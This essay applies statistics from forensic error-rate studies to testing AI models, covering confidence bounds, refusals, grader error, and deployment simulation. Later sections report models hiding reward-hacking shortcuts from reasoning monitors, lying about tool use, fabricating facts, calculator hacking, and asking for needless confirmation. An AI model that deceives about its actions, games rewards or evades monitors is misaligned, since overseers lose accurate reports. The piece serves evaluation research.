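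One participant made most of the erroneous identifications, and no other examiner repeated any of them. According to To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, the examiners gave 11,394 responses to different-source pairs, so the measured rate of 0.2 percent represents about 23 errors. Without that one participant, the rate would have been lower by roughly half or more. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular examiner's performance, since most made no false matches.

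### What a test without failures can prove

A measured error rate is only an estimate, because another sample of cases would have given a slightly different rate. The upper confidence bound allows for this variation and is easiest to calculate when there are no failures.

Suppose a system fails each case with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The probability of passing one case is 1 − *p*, and the probability of passing *n* cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of *p* at which such a run of successes would have a probability of only 5 percent:

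(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

In PCAST's example of no errors in 100 tests, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or about 3 percent. If the true rate were higher, 100 tests would produce at least one error more than 95 percent of the time.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the approximation *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It slightly overestimates *p* when *n* is small (30 percent instead of 26 percent for *n* = 10) and is very accurate when *n* is large.

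In the retest, examiners repeated none of the four false matches, but by the exact formula that result is compatible with their repeating such errors up to 53 percent of the time. Even if the 4,083 different-source comparisons in the 2011 study had produced no false matches, the upper bound on the false-match rate would have been about 1 in 1,400.

Turning the formula round gives the number of cases that a developer needs to run, without a single failure, to support a given rate:

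| Failure rate to support | Independent cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in 10 million | 29,957,322 |

A developer who claims that an assistant misreports its tool use in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations would therefore need about 300,000 test conversations with no misreports. That is feasible if software can compare each report with the log, but not if a person has to read every one carefully. If society would accept a catastrophe once in 365 billion conversations, the same rule requires about 1.1 trillion test conversations without one, which would take 300 years at 10 million conversations a day.

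The bound is also easy to misread. PCAST recommended telling juries that the error rate "could be as high as" the bound. Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies*, correctly object that jurors can't tell from this how probable such a high rate is. The 95 percent means that if researchers ran many such studies, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95 percent of them. To give a probability for the true rate itself, we have to assume how plausible each rate was before the test. If the test finds no failures, though, and we start by treating every possible rate as equally plausible, there is a 95 percent probability that the true rate is below a number almost identical to the bound.

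### Allowing for a few failures

Most large tests produce some failures. The same reasoning still works, except that we now look for the value of *p* at which the system would have a 5 percent chance of doing *this well or better*. With one failure in 100 cases, that means adding the probability of no failures to the probability of exactly one:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ + 100*p*(1 − *p*)⁹⁹ = 0.05

The 100 in the second term is there because any of the 100 cases could have been the one that failed. The solution is 4.7 percent. In general, for *k* failures in *n* cases, the bound is the value of *p* that solves

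Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* cases fail. Statisticians call this the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson bound, and a computer can solve it immediately. When failures are rare, the answer is close to a fixed number divided by *n*, just as in the rule of three:

| Failures in the test | Approximate upper bound | Cases needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
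|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 775,000 |
| 6 | 11.84/*n* | 1,184,000 |
| 10 | 16.96/*n* | 1,696,000 |

For the 2011 fingerprint study, PCAST left out inconclusive answers, which reduced the comparisons to 3,628. Six of these were false matches, a measured rate of 0.17 percent. The upper bound on the rate is 11.84/3,628, or 0.33 percent, which is 1 in 306.

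PCAST accepts three other common ways of calculating the bound and says they all give very similar results. For no errors in 100 tests, however, the four methods give bounds ranging from 1.9 to 3.2 percent. The method is therefore another thing to choose before seeing the data.

A good system can also fail the test. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, half the claimed rate. In 300,000 conversations it would fail 1.5 times on average, and it would have only a 22 percent chance of finishing without a failure. If the test instead allows up to 10 failures in about 1.7 million conversations, the assistant's chance of passing rises to about 76 percent. The developer should choose the larger test at the start. Starting with 300,000 conversations and extending the test whenever a failure turns up gives a bad system several chances to pass, which raises the risk of wrongly accepting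 it above 5 percent.

### Why repeated runs count for less

All of these calculations assume independent cases, which real tests rarely have. In the fingerprint studies, each examiner judged many pairs and many examiners judged each pair, so a careless examiner or a misleading pair produces several errors. PCAST treated the responses as independent anyway. Hendricks and Neumann reanalysed the 2011 data by simulating the whole study a million times, with error rates that varied from one examiner to another. Their interval for the rate of false identifications ran from 0.00 to 0.48 percent, compared with 0.04 to 0.24 percent assuming independence.

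The basic objection is sound, but I would not put much weight on the exact width of the new interval. Their method also gives a range of 18 to 40 percent for how often examiners find a latent print from a same-source pair unusable. That seems far too wide for more than 11,000 responses, so some of the widening probably comes from approximations in the simulation. But their simulation also left out differences in difficulty between pairs, and including them would widen the interval further.

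A second opinion is also less useful when both examiners tend to make the same mistakes. The chance that two examiners make the same mistake is the product of their error rates only if their mistakes are independent. The Justice Department suggested this calculation to PCAST for cases where one examiner checks another. In the 2011 study, no two examiners made the same false match, but two examiners made the same false exclusion more often than independence would predict, because some pairs of prints fooled many examiners. Two copies of the same language model probably share even more of their mistakes.

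In tests of AI systems, dependence most often arises because the same prompt is run many times. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 prompts, runs each 100 times, and sees no failures in the 100,000 runs. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 33,000. But a model that handles a prompt correctly once will probably do so again, so the 100th run adds much less information than a new prompt would.

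Statisticians measure this with the within-prompt correlation, ρ. It is 0 if runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if every run of a prompt gives the same result. With *m* runs per prompt, the *design effect* is the factor by which repetition inflates the variance of the measured rate:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Even a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. Dividing 100,000 by 10.9 gives an effective sample of about 9,200 independent runs, which raises the bound from about 1 in 33,000 to about 1 in 3,100.

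This approximation is shaky for rare events because the formula describes the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. A test without failures also provides no data for estimating ρ, so the developer has to take a value from elsewhere. In the worst case, 1 prompt in 334 makes the model fail every time and the rest never do. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would then miss all the failing ones about 5 percent of the time, however many times the developer ran each prompt. Without any assumption about ρ, the 100,000 runs therefore support a bound of only about 1 in 330.

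Running 100,000 different prompts once each solves this problem. It takes about as much computing and supports the full 1 in 33,000, provided that the prompts are drawn independently. Filling 100 different names into each of a thousand templates would recreate the problem. Most developers are therefore limited far more by the supply of realistic cases with known answers than by computing time.

### Error bars for AI agents

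Researchers have measured this correlation for AI agents, and it is usually much higher than 0.1. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents on two sets of questions, usually 64 times per question. On GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks such as web research and calculation, the correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. On FRAMES, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, it ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71. Running each of the 50 FRAMES questions 64 times produced 3,200 answers. At those correlations, these answers estimate the error rate only about as precisely as 70 to 100 independent answers would.

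Mustahsan and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed budget. If σ_b² is the variance between questions, σ_w² the variance between runs of the same question, *n* the number of questions and *T* the number of runs of each, then

variance of the average score = σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nT*)

When the total number of runs is fixed, variation between runs of the same question adds the same amount to the error however the runs are divided. The standard error can therefore be reduced only by using more questions and running each one fewer times. For example, with 400 runs and five times as much variance between questions as within them, 100 questions run 4 times each give a standard error 68 percent lower than 10 questions run 40 times each.

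Many published scores come from a single run of each task and have no error bars. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested how much scores vary between runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems where automatic tests check whether the agent's repair works. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

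The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the randomness to zero did not help, because the hardware and software that run the model introduce tiny differences, and an early difference can lead the agent to take different steps. So if a new agent scores 33 percent and the old one scored 31, on one run each, the improvement may be pure luck. Rankings have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for calculating error bars, includes a reanalysis of one public comparison of models in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

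Among the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, one solved 34.4 percent of the problems in an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once and 15.5 percent every time. If every problem had been equally hard and the attempts independent, those figures would have been about 88 percent and 0.5 percent. The actual figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others, a pattern called high within-task correlation.

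The agent's score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and averaging ten runs cuts that to about 0.5. But the 500 problems are only a sample of those the agent might meet, which adds roughly another 1.5 points of uncertainty. Repeating the runs on the same problems doesn't reduce this second uncertainty.

Repeated runs are still the right way to measure repeatability. A user who gives an agent a job once wants to know whether it will succeed that time, and an average over many jobs doesn't answer that. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents on 108 professional tasks, five times each. Depending on the agent, the results for 18 to 46 percent of the tasks varied between pass, partial success and failure from run to run.

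More capable models are not clearly more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. They scored an agent's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always gets the same result, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. Consistency remained low even as accuracy rose, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Some of the smaller models' consistency is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that fails a task every time also scores 1.

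## Scoring hard cases, refusals and missing answers

Sometimes examiners decline to decide, AI models refuse a request, or test runs crash halfway. Before calculating an error rate, testers have to choose whether to count each of these as a success, as a failure or not at all. The choice can change the rate by more than the width of its confidence interval.

PCAST gives the extreme example of a method that is tested 1,000 times and produces 990 inconclusive results, 10 false matches and no correct answers. Its false positive rate is 1 percent if all examinations are counted, but 100 percent if only the conclusive ones are. PCAST sees some use in both figures but thinks juries should hear the 100 percent figure, because the evidence against a defendant is typically a conclusive result.

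### A firearms test where nothing matched

Crime laboratories must regularly test their examiners to keep their accreditation, and many buy proficiency tests from Collaborative Testing Services. In 2023 the company sent out a bullet from a known gun and asked which of four other bullets came from the same gun. None did, because three came from a second gun and the fourth came from a different type of gun that leaves visibly different marks.

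Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, analysed the answers of about 280 examiners. On the three hard bullets, the examiners gave 161 false matches, 272 correct eliminations and 407 inconclusive answers. The error rate depends on what happens to the 407:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive is correct, easy bullet included | 162/1,119 | 14.5% |
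| Inconclusive is correct, hard bullets only | 161/840 | 19.2% |
| Inconclusive does not count, hard bullets only | 161/433 | 37.2% |
| Inconclusive is an error, hard bullets only | 568/840 | 67.6% |

(Scurich and Albright give "as high as 35%" for the rate without inconclusive answers, but the counts in their own table give 37.)

The company scored inconclusive answers as correct, partly because of trial runs at three laboratories. An examiner could therefore have got full marks on the hard bullets by writing "inconclusive" three times without looking at them. Counting every inconclusive answer as an error would also be unfair, because some bullets really were too poorly marked. A committee of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, the main professional body, reviewed the results and learned that one laboratory had bought two copies of the test, and that only one copy had bullets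 marked clearly enough for a decision. The pooled error rate therefore depends on which copies the examiners happened to receive as well as on their skill.

Examiners also change their answers to suit the rules they think apply. Some who made false matches had assumed there had to be a match somewhere. One wrongly believed the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers, so picked the nearest definite one.

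About 22 percent of the examiners, roughly 62 people, made at least one false match, and those 62 averaged more than two each. That is unsurprising, since the three hard bullets came from the same gun. So for calculating a confidence bound, the test was closer to 280 independent cases than to 840.

The scoring of inconclusive answers matters much less when examiners rarely give them. In the 2011 fingerprint study, leaving these answers out barely changes the false positive rate. Examiners were much less decisive about prints from the same finger, so leaving out inconclusive answers raises the false exclusion rate from 7.5 to 10.9 percent, based on the counts Hendricks and Neumann reproduce.

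### Why most proficiency tests are easy

The 2023 result shocked the profession because examiners usually get 1 percent or less wrong on the company's firearms tests. Those tests are easy by design. The company's customers are laboratories that want their staff to pass, and its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. The company says that its tests do not establish error rates for the whole profession, but lawyers and examiners often treat them in court as if they do.

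The scoring seems to have become more lenient too. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) cites court testimony that the company counted inconclusive answers as errors until about 1998. The company apparently changed this rule partly because error rates in firearms tests were high. Fixing the analysis in advance should prevent people from changing a scoring rule because the results look bad.

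Scurich and Albright set out six criteria for a good proficiency test. The questions should vary enough in difficulty to separate the best examiners from the worst. Test makers should score every answer, including inconclusive ones. They should also state and defend their scoring rule, including whether a "correct" answer is the true one or the one most examiners gave. All examiners should get equally hard tests. They should receive no irrelevant information that might suggest an answer. Anyone who checks an examiner's conclusion should not know what it was. In the 2023 test, a colleague who knew the first examiner's conclusion confirmed at least one of the false matches.

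A test that meets all six criteria can still give a misleading error rate for casework, because a test that is good at ranking examiners may contain far more hard questions than real cases do. If examiners get 0.1 percent of easy comparisons wrong and 5 percent of hard ones, their error rate is 2.55 percent on a test that is half hard, but 0.59 percent in a laboratory where one comparison in ten is hard. Testers can report a separate rate for each level of difficulty, so that each laboratory can weight the rates by its own mix of cases. Nobody has done this for the 2023 test, and Scurich and Albright accept that its false positive rate may not apply to real cases.

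They would also like examiners to rate their confidence in every judgement instead of choosing between a definite answer and "inconclusive". Researchers could then measure how well each examiner tells matching pairs from non-matching ones, separately from how cautious the examiner is. This would help them distinguish an examiner who answers "inconclusive" to avoid committing from one who sees less in the marks.

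### No false matches in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 51 such firearms cases, which 11 examiners completed between December 2015 and June 2021. The examiners declared no false matches or false eliminations. But they called 106 of the 143 non-matching comparisons inconclusive, so they reached a decision on only 37 of them.

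With no errors, the upper confidence bound on the false positive rate is 2.1 percent for 143 comparisons and 7.8 percent for 37 decisions. Thirteen of the 37 decisions were easy. They involved bullets, and the examiners eliminated all of them on class characteristics, which are features, such as calibre, that all guns of one design share. Without these 13, the bound rises to about 12 percent.

A defendant might care more about how often a declared match is wrong. The Houston examiners declared 267 matches, all correct, which gives an upper bound of 1.1 percent on that error rate. This is the most favorable figure, but it depends on the mix of cases, and the test contained 2.7 matching comparisons for every non-matching one.

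All of these bounds are too low because they treat the comparisons as independent, when many shared a bullet, a gun or an examiner. For example, one examiner made 62 comparisons across two cases and called 50 of them inconclusive, which was more than a fifth of all the inconclusive answers in the study.

The laboratory accepts an inconclusive answer if the item has too little detail to support a decision. Staff deliberately included some poor items, such as bullets from Glock pistols, which tend to mark them badly. Neuman and colleagues argue that examiners might make mistakes if they had to decide on such items. They compare an inconclusive answer to the detection limit in toxicology, the level below which a test cannot measure how much of a drug is present.

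This is a good argument against treating every inconclusive answer as an error, but somebody still has to show that the item was too poor for an examiner to reach a decision. The manager who prepared the items usually had some idea of whether it was, but staff didn't consistently write this down in advance, so it is hard to tell how many of the 106 answers were sensible and how many were overcautious.

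The examiners also said "inconclusive" 74 percent of the time when the items came from different guns, but only 31 percent of the time when they came from the same gun. Neuman and colleagues attribute this to the higher burden of proof for an elimination. Whatever the reason, an inconclusive answer in this test was mild evidence that the guns were different, so a jury would be wrong to take it to mean "it could well be the defendant's gun".

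### Volunteers and missing answers

Unlike inconclusive answers, missing answers don't appear in a study's data. Khan and Carriquiry looked at missing answers in black-box studies, and at people who never took part. As far as they could tell, every such study had relied on volunteers, and many lacked a large share of the answers. For example, about a third of the examiners who signed up for the 2011 fingerprint study are missing from its results.

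Their main example is a study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, often called Ames II. The FBI has used it in court to argue that firearms examiners rarely make false matches. In the bullet comparisons, 173 examiners gave 2,842 responses to pairs from different guns. Twenty of those responses, or 0.7 percent, were false matches, all made by the same ten examiners.

The researchers accepted only working examiners who belonged to the professional association and were employed by accredited public laboratories in the United States. Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts in a legal database of expert witnesses and found that only 38 percent were both members of the association and public employees. The 60 are not a random sample either, but many people who testify plainly could not have joined the study. It is less clear that those excluded make more mistakes. Accredited laboratories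 have to test their staff, which ought to reduce mistakes, but nobody has measured by how much.

The missing answers could matter more. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that, in the part of the study that measured accuracy, examiners left at least 17.9 percent of the different-source bullet comparisons unanswered, or about 618 of 3,460. The false-match rate would be 0.6 percent if none of those 618 had been false matches, and 18 percent if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the published confidence interval of 0.3 to 1.4 percent does not account for this uncertainty.

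Khan and Carriquiry simulated a study in which ten examiners were very error-prone and all examiners skipped 87 percent of the comparisons they would have got wrong. The error rate was 0.7 percent among the comparisons they answered, the same as in Ames II, but 3.6 percent when the skipped comparisons were included.

Data that the FBI released later count against this explanation. All the false matches came from examiners who had answered everything, while each of the others had left exactly half of their comparisons blank. Those examiners seem more likely to have been busy and returned only one of two packets than to have avoided hard bullets. Khan and Carriquiry acknowledge the mismatch and never offered 3.6 percent as an estimate for Ames II. Still, the released data don't show which comparisons went unanswered, so nobody outside the project can rule out a smaller bias.

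Khan and Carriquiry found somewhat better evidence in a study of palm prints. Examiners employed outside the United States made half of the false matches, although they were only 18 percent of the active participants. They also accounted for 14 of the 49 examiners who skipped more than half of the test, compared with about 9 expected by chance. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories, another group that seemed to make more errors, also skipped more. But Khan and Carriquiry checked four such groups. The results for these two were only borderline statistically significant, and the other two showed no effect. The evidence is suggestive, and researchers could easily improve it by publishing a list of every comparison they assigned, answered or not.

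### Refusals and the cost of a wrong answer

An AI model that refuses a request or says it doesn't know resembles an examiner who answers "inconclusive". Suppose that two medical assistants each receive the same 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Assistant B | 720 | 30 | 250 |

Assistant A gives more right answers, but assistant B has a lower error rate, whether we count all the questions (3 percent against 10) or only those each assistant answered (4 percent against 10). To choose between them, we have to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If each wrong answer carries a penalty of *w* and each declined question a penalty of *d*, A's total penalty is 100*w* and B's is 30*w* + 250*d*. B is better if a wrong answer is more than about 3.6 times as bad as no answer, which is probably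 true for drug doses but may not be for film trivia.

The same costs determine when a system ought to decline. If it has a probability *q* of being right, then answering costs (1 − *q*)*w* on average, so declining is better whenever

*q* < 1 − *d*/*w*

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as no answer, the system should decline unless it is at least 90 percent sure. If testers count a refusal as an ordinary failure, declining is as bad as a wrong answer, so the system should always guess. If they count it as a success, declining carries no penalty, so the system should decline unless it is certain. These are the two rules that firearms experts argue over, and both are extremes that reward bad behaviour. Developers train and select AI models for high scores, so a rule that rewards guessing is likely to produce models that guess.

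Before the test, the developer should write down how bad a refusal is compared with an error, or at least commit to publishing the refusal rate next to the error rate. How to score a refusal also depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that an assistant reports accurately on its tools, a refusal would count as a pass, because it contains no false statement about them. But then an assistant could halve its failure rate by refusing half of its tasks. It would be better to count only conversations in which the assistant used a tool.

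When testers check whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, they should treat a refusal as a missing answer, because a model that refuses to attack a computer network may still be able to do it.

### Crashed and discarded runs

Tests of AI agents also lose data when a tool stops responding, a run exceeds its time limit or someone discards a result that looks odd. Dropping these runs is harmless only if they would have failed as often as the rest. Their failure rate would often have been higher, because long and difficult tasks give an agent more chances both to crash and to make mistakes.

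If 50 of 1,000 runs crash and 10 of the other 950 fail, dropping the crashes gives a failure rate of 1.1 percent. Over all 1,000 runs, the rate is 1 percent if every crashed run would have succeeded and 6 percent if every one would have failed. A report can give this range in one line, which shows readers how much the crashed runs could change the result.

Losing even a few runs can ruin a test for very rare failures. If a developer discards just 300 of the 300,000 conversations needed to support a rate of 1 in 100,000, all 300 could in principle be failures, and the remaining data alone would no longer rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. The developer can resolve most of this uncertainty by reading the logs of the discarded conversations up to the point where each one stopped. Rerunning every crashed conversation until it finishes can hide failures, because it replaces the runs most likely to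 contain them with runs that went smoothly.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers usually have another AI model grade them. Suppose that the assistant fails in 1 conversation in 10,000. The grader catches 90 percent of the failures, but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the good conversations. In a million conversations, the results would be:

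| | Grader raises an alarm | Grader sees no problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good conversations | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The grader reports 10,089 failures, about 1 percent of the conversations, which is 100 times the real failure rate. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the reported failures are real. If the developer improved the assistant until it never failed, the reported rate would barely change.

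In principle, we can correct for this. If *s* is the grader's sensitivity, *f* its false positive rate and *p* the true failure rate, then the share of conversations that set off an alarm is

*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

and therefore

*p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

But the correction needs an extremely accurate value of *f*. If the developer uses 0.9 percent when *f* is really 1 percent, the formula gives a failure rate of 12 in 10,000, which is 12 times the true rate. If the developer uses 1.1 percent, the formula gives a negative failure rate. Measuring *f* to within 0.01 of a percentage point would take about 3.8 million conversations that the developer already knows to be good, and the remaining uncertainty would still be as large as the failure rate.

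Having people recheck the alarms takes much less work. Reading 10,089 conversations is laborious but feasible, and careful readers would reduce the alarms to the 90 real failures. They would not find the 10 that the grader missed, which are among the almost 990,000 other conversations. To estimate the share of failures that the grader catches, *s*, the developer can plant known failures and count how many it flags. If a test then produces no confirmed failures in *n* conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/(*sn*) instead of 3/*n*, so a grader that catches only half of the failures doubles the number of conversations needed for the same bound. This works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones, and people who invent failures for a test may well make them too obvious.

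A grader's sensitivity can also fall when the model it grades changes. Many graders read the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because the reasoning often shows when the model has taken a shortcut. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts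 that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

A grader that detected shortcuts only when the model mentioned them could therefore have caught at most 89 percent of them at the start and 64 percent at the end, with no change to the grader. Its reports would have shown a large improvement while the model was getting worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused it to mention them less. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

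Developers who use such a grader should measure its sensitivity again after each round of training, using planted shortcuts that the model does not mention. Where they can, they should also check the model's actions directly, for example by comparing its reports with the tool log.

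## Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

Real conversations make the most representative test cases for a chat assistant, but an unreleased model hasn't had any. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, therefore uses the new model to replay old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation, and reports its forecasting results, which are mixed. The method is the closest AI counterpart to testing fingerprint examiners on representative casework.

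### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers start by drawing user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They delete everything after each chosen message and call what remains the prefix. For example, somebody planning a holiday with ChatGPT might ask it, in the third message, to look up the exchange rate and convert a hotel bill. If the researchers draw that message, the prefix ends with that request.

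The unreleased model then writes the next reply under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product. Because it writes only one reply, the method can't capture how the user would have reacted or failures that build up over several replies. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any that it finds and write instructions for an AI grader to recognise each kind. They then freeze the instructions and run the grader on the new replies. If the grader finds lies about tools in 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast for the released model is the same rate. The developer can use these forecasts when deciding whether to release the model.

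After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They check whether each kind of misbehaviour became more or less common as forecast, how close the forecast rates were to the observed ones, and whether the audit missed anything important.

This last step checks the forecast but not the grader. The researchers in the fingerprint studies knew who had left each print, but here the same grader produces both the forecast and the rate it is compared with. A grader that misses half of all lies before the release will probably miss about half of them afterwards too, and the forecast will look accurate. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but every "measured rate" below is only the rate at which a grader flagged misbehaviour.

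### Four models and twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. The team removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and outside software that calls the models directly. The rates therefore describe much, but not all, of the models' use.

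The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool.

GPT-5.4 was the real test, because the team had analysed the earlier releases in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and three hypotheses. The first two were that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming every rate stayed the same as under the previous model, and more accurate than forecasts based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more.

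This comes close to meeting PCAST's condition that researchers fix the design and analysis in advance. The team filed its first forecasts in early March 2026, around the time GPT-5.4 was released. It then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These main forecasts were blind to the results but came too late to inform the release decision. After seeing the outcomes, the team also corrected two errors in the figures it compared its forecasts with. The final analysis was therefore no longer blind, but both corrections made deployment simulation look worse, so there is little reason to suspect cheating.

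### Comparing the forecasts with simpler ones

Williams and colleagues publish the results for all 20 categories. These eight show the range, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
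| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a clear success. The rate more than tripled from one model to the next, and the forecast was within 5 percent of it. (The measured rate is about 1 in 480 replies. The imaginary developer in the earlier example promised at most 1 in 100,000 conversations.)

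Across three releases, the forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others, so even a forecast that only roughly separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate strongly with the measured rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 in both cases.

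For the formal comparisons, the team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual outcome. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader finds *K* cases in *N* replies, the penalty is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]/*N*

which is smallest when *p* equals the observed share, *K*/*N*. The team then averaged the difference in penalty between two sets of forecasts over all the categories.

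Deployment simulation had a lower average penalty than the difficult prompts, which OpenAI collects from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. Only nine categories had such prompts. If neither method were better, the difference in each category would be equally likely to favour either one, which gives 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns. In 24 of these, simulation's average advantage is at least as large as the one observed, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

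This is weak evidence. The forecasts from early March gave a p-value of 0.13, and Williams and colleagues say the final result should not count as confirmatory. The difficult prompts were also at a disadvantage, because the team converted scores on them into rates by fitting a line for each category through only three earlier models. For non-violent crime, this turned GPT-5.4's perfect score into a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, while the measured rate was 11.4.

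The test gives no reason to think simulation was better than assuming no change (p = 0.66). Simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly higher average penalty. Common kinds of misbehaviour dominate this average. Being wrong by a factor of 2.5 about fabricated facts added more to the penalty than being wrong by a factor of 21 about calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, simulation would have had the lower average. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, gives a reason to distrust that category, since it describes the grader as less precise there. But dropping a category after seeing the results would be like leaving out the clerical errors in the Miami-Dade fingerprint study.

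Williams and colleagues emphasise large changes, which matter most when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. In 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation beat the assumption of no change. But this comparison is biased towards simulation, because it includes only categories where assuming no change was wrong by at least that much. Nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

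Simulation seems useful for predicting whether a rate will go up or down. It can be compared with the difficult prompts on 13 large changes across the three releases. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts could not indicate any change. Without those three comparisons, simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the prompts 7 times.

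### Using a web browser as a calculator

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is when the model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For example, if a user wanted a hotel bill converted to another currency, the model might enter the multiplication into the browser and present the answer as something it had looked up. Williams and colleagues class this as reward hacking, and they know of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period.

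When the team later used GPT-5.1 to replay GPT-5's conversations, the automated audit found calculator hacking. OpenAI could have discovered it this way before the release, even though the old conversations did not contain it. This is a strength of the method, because the testers did not have to think of the behaviour first. But this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to the researchers, so it provides little evidence of how many unknown behaviours an audit would catch.

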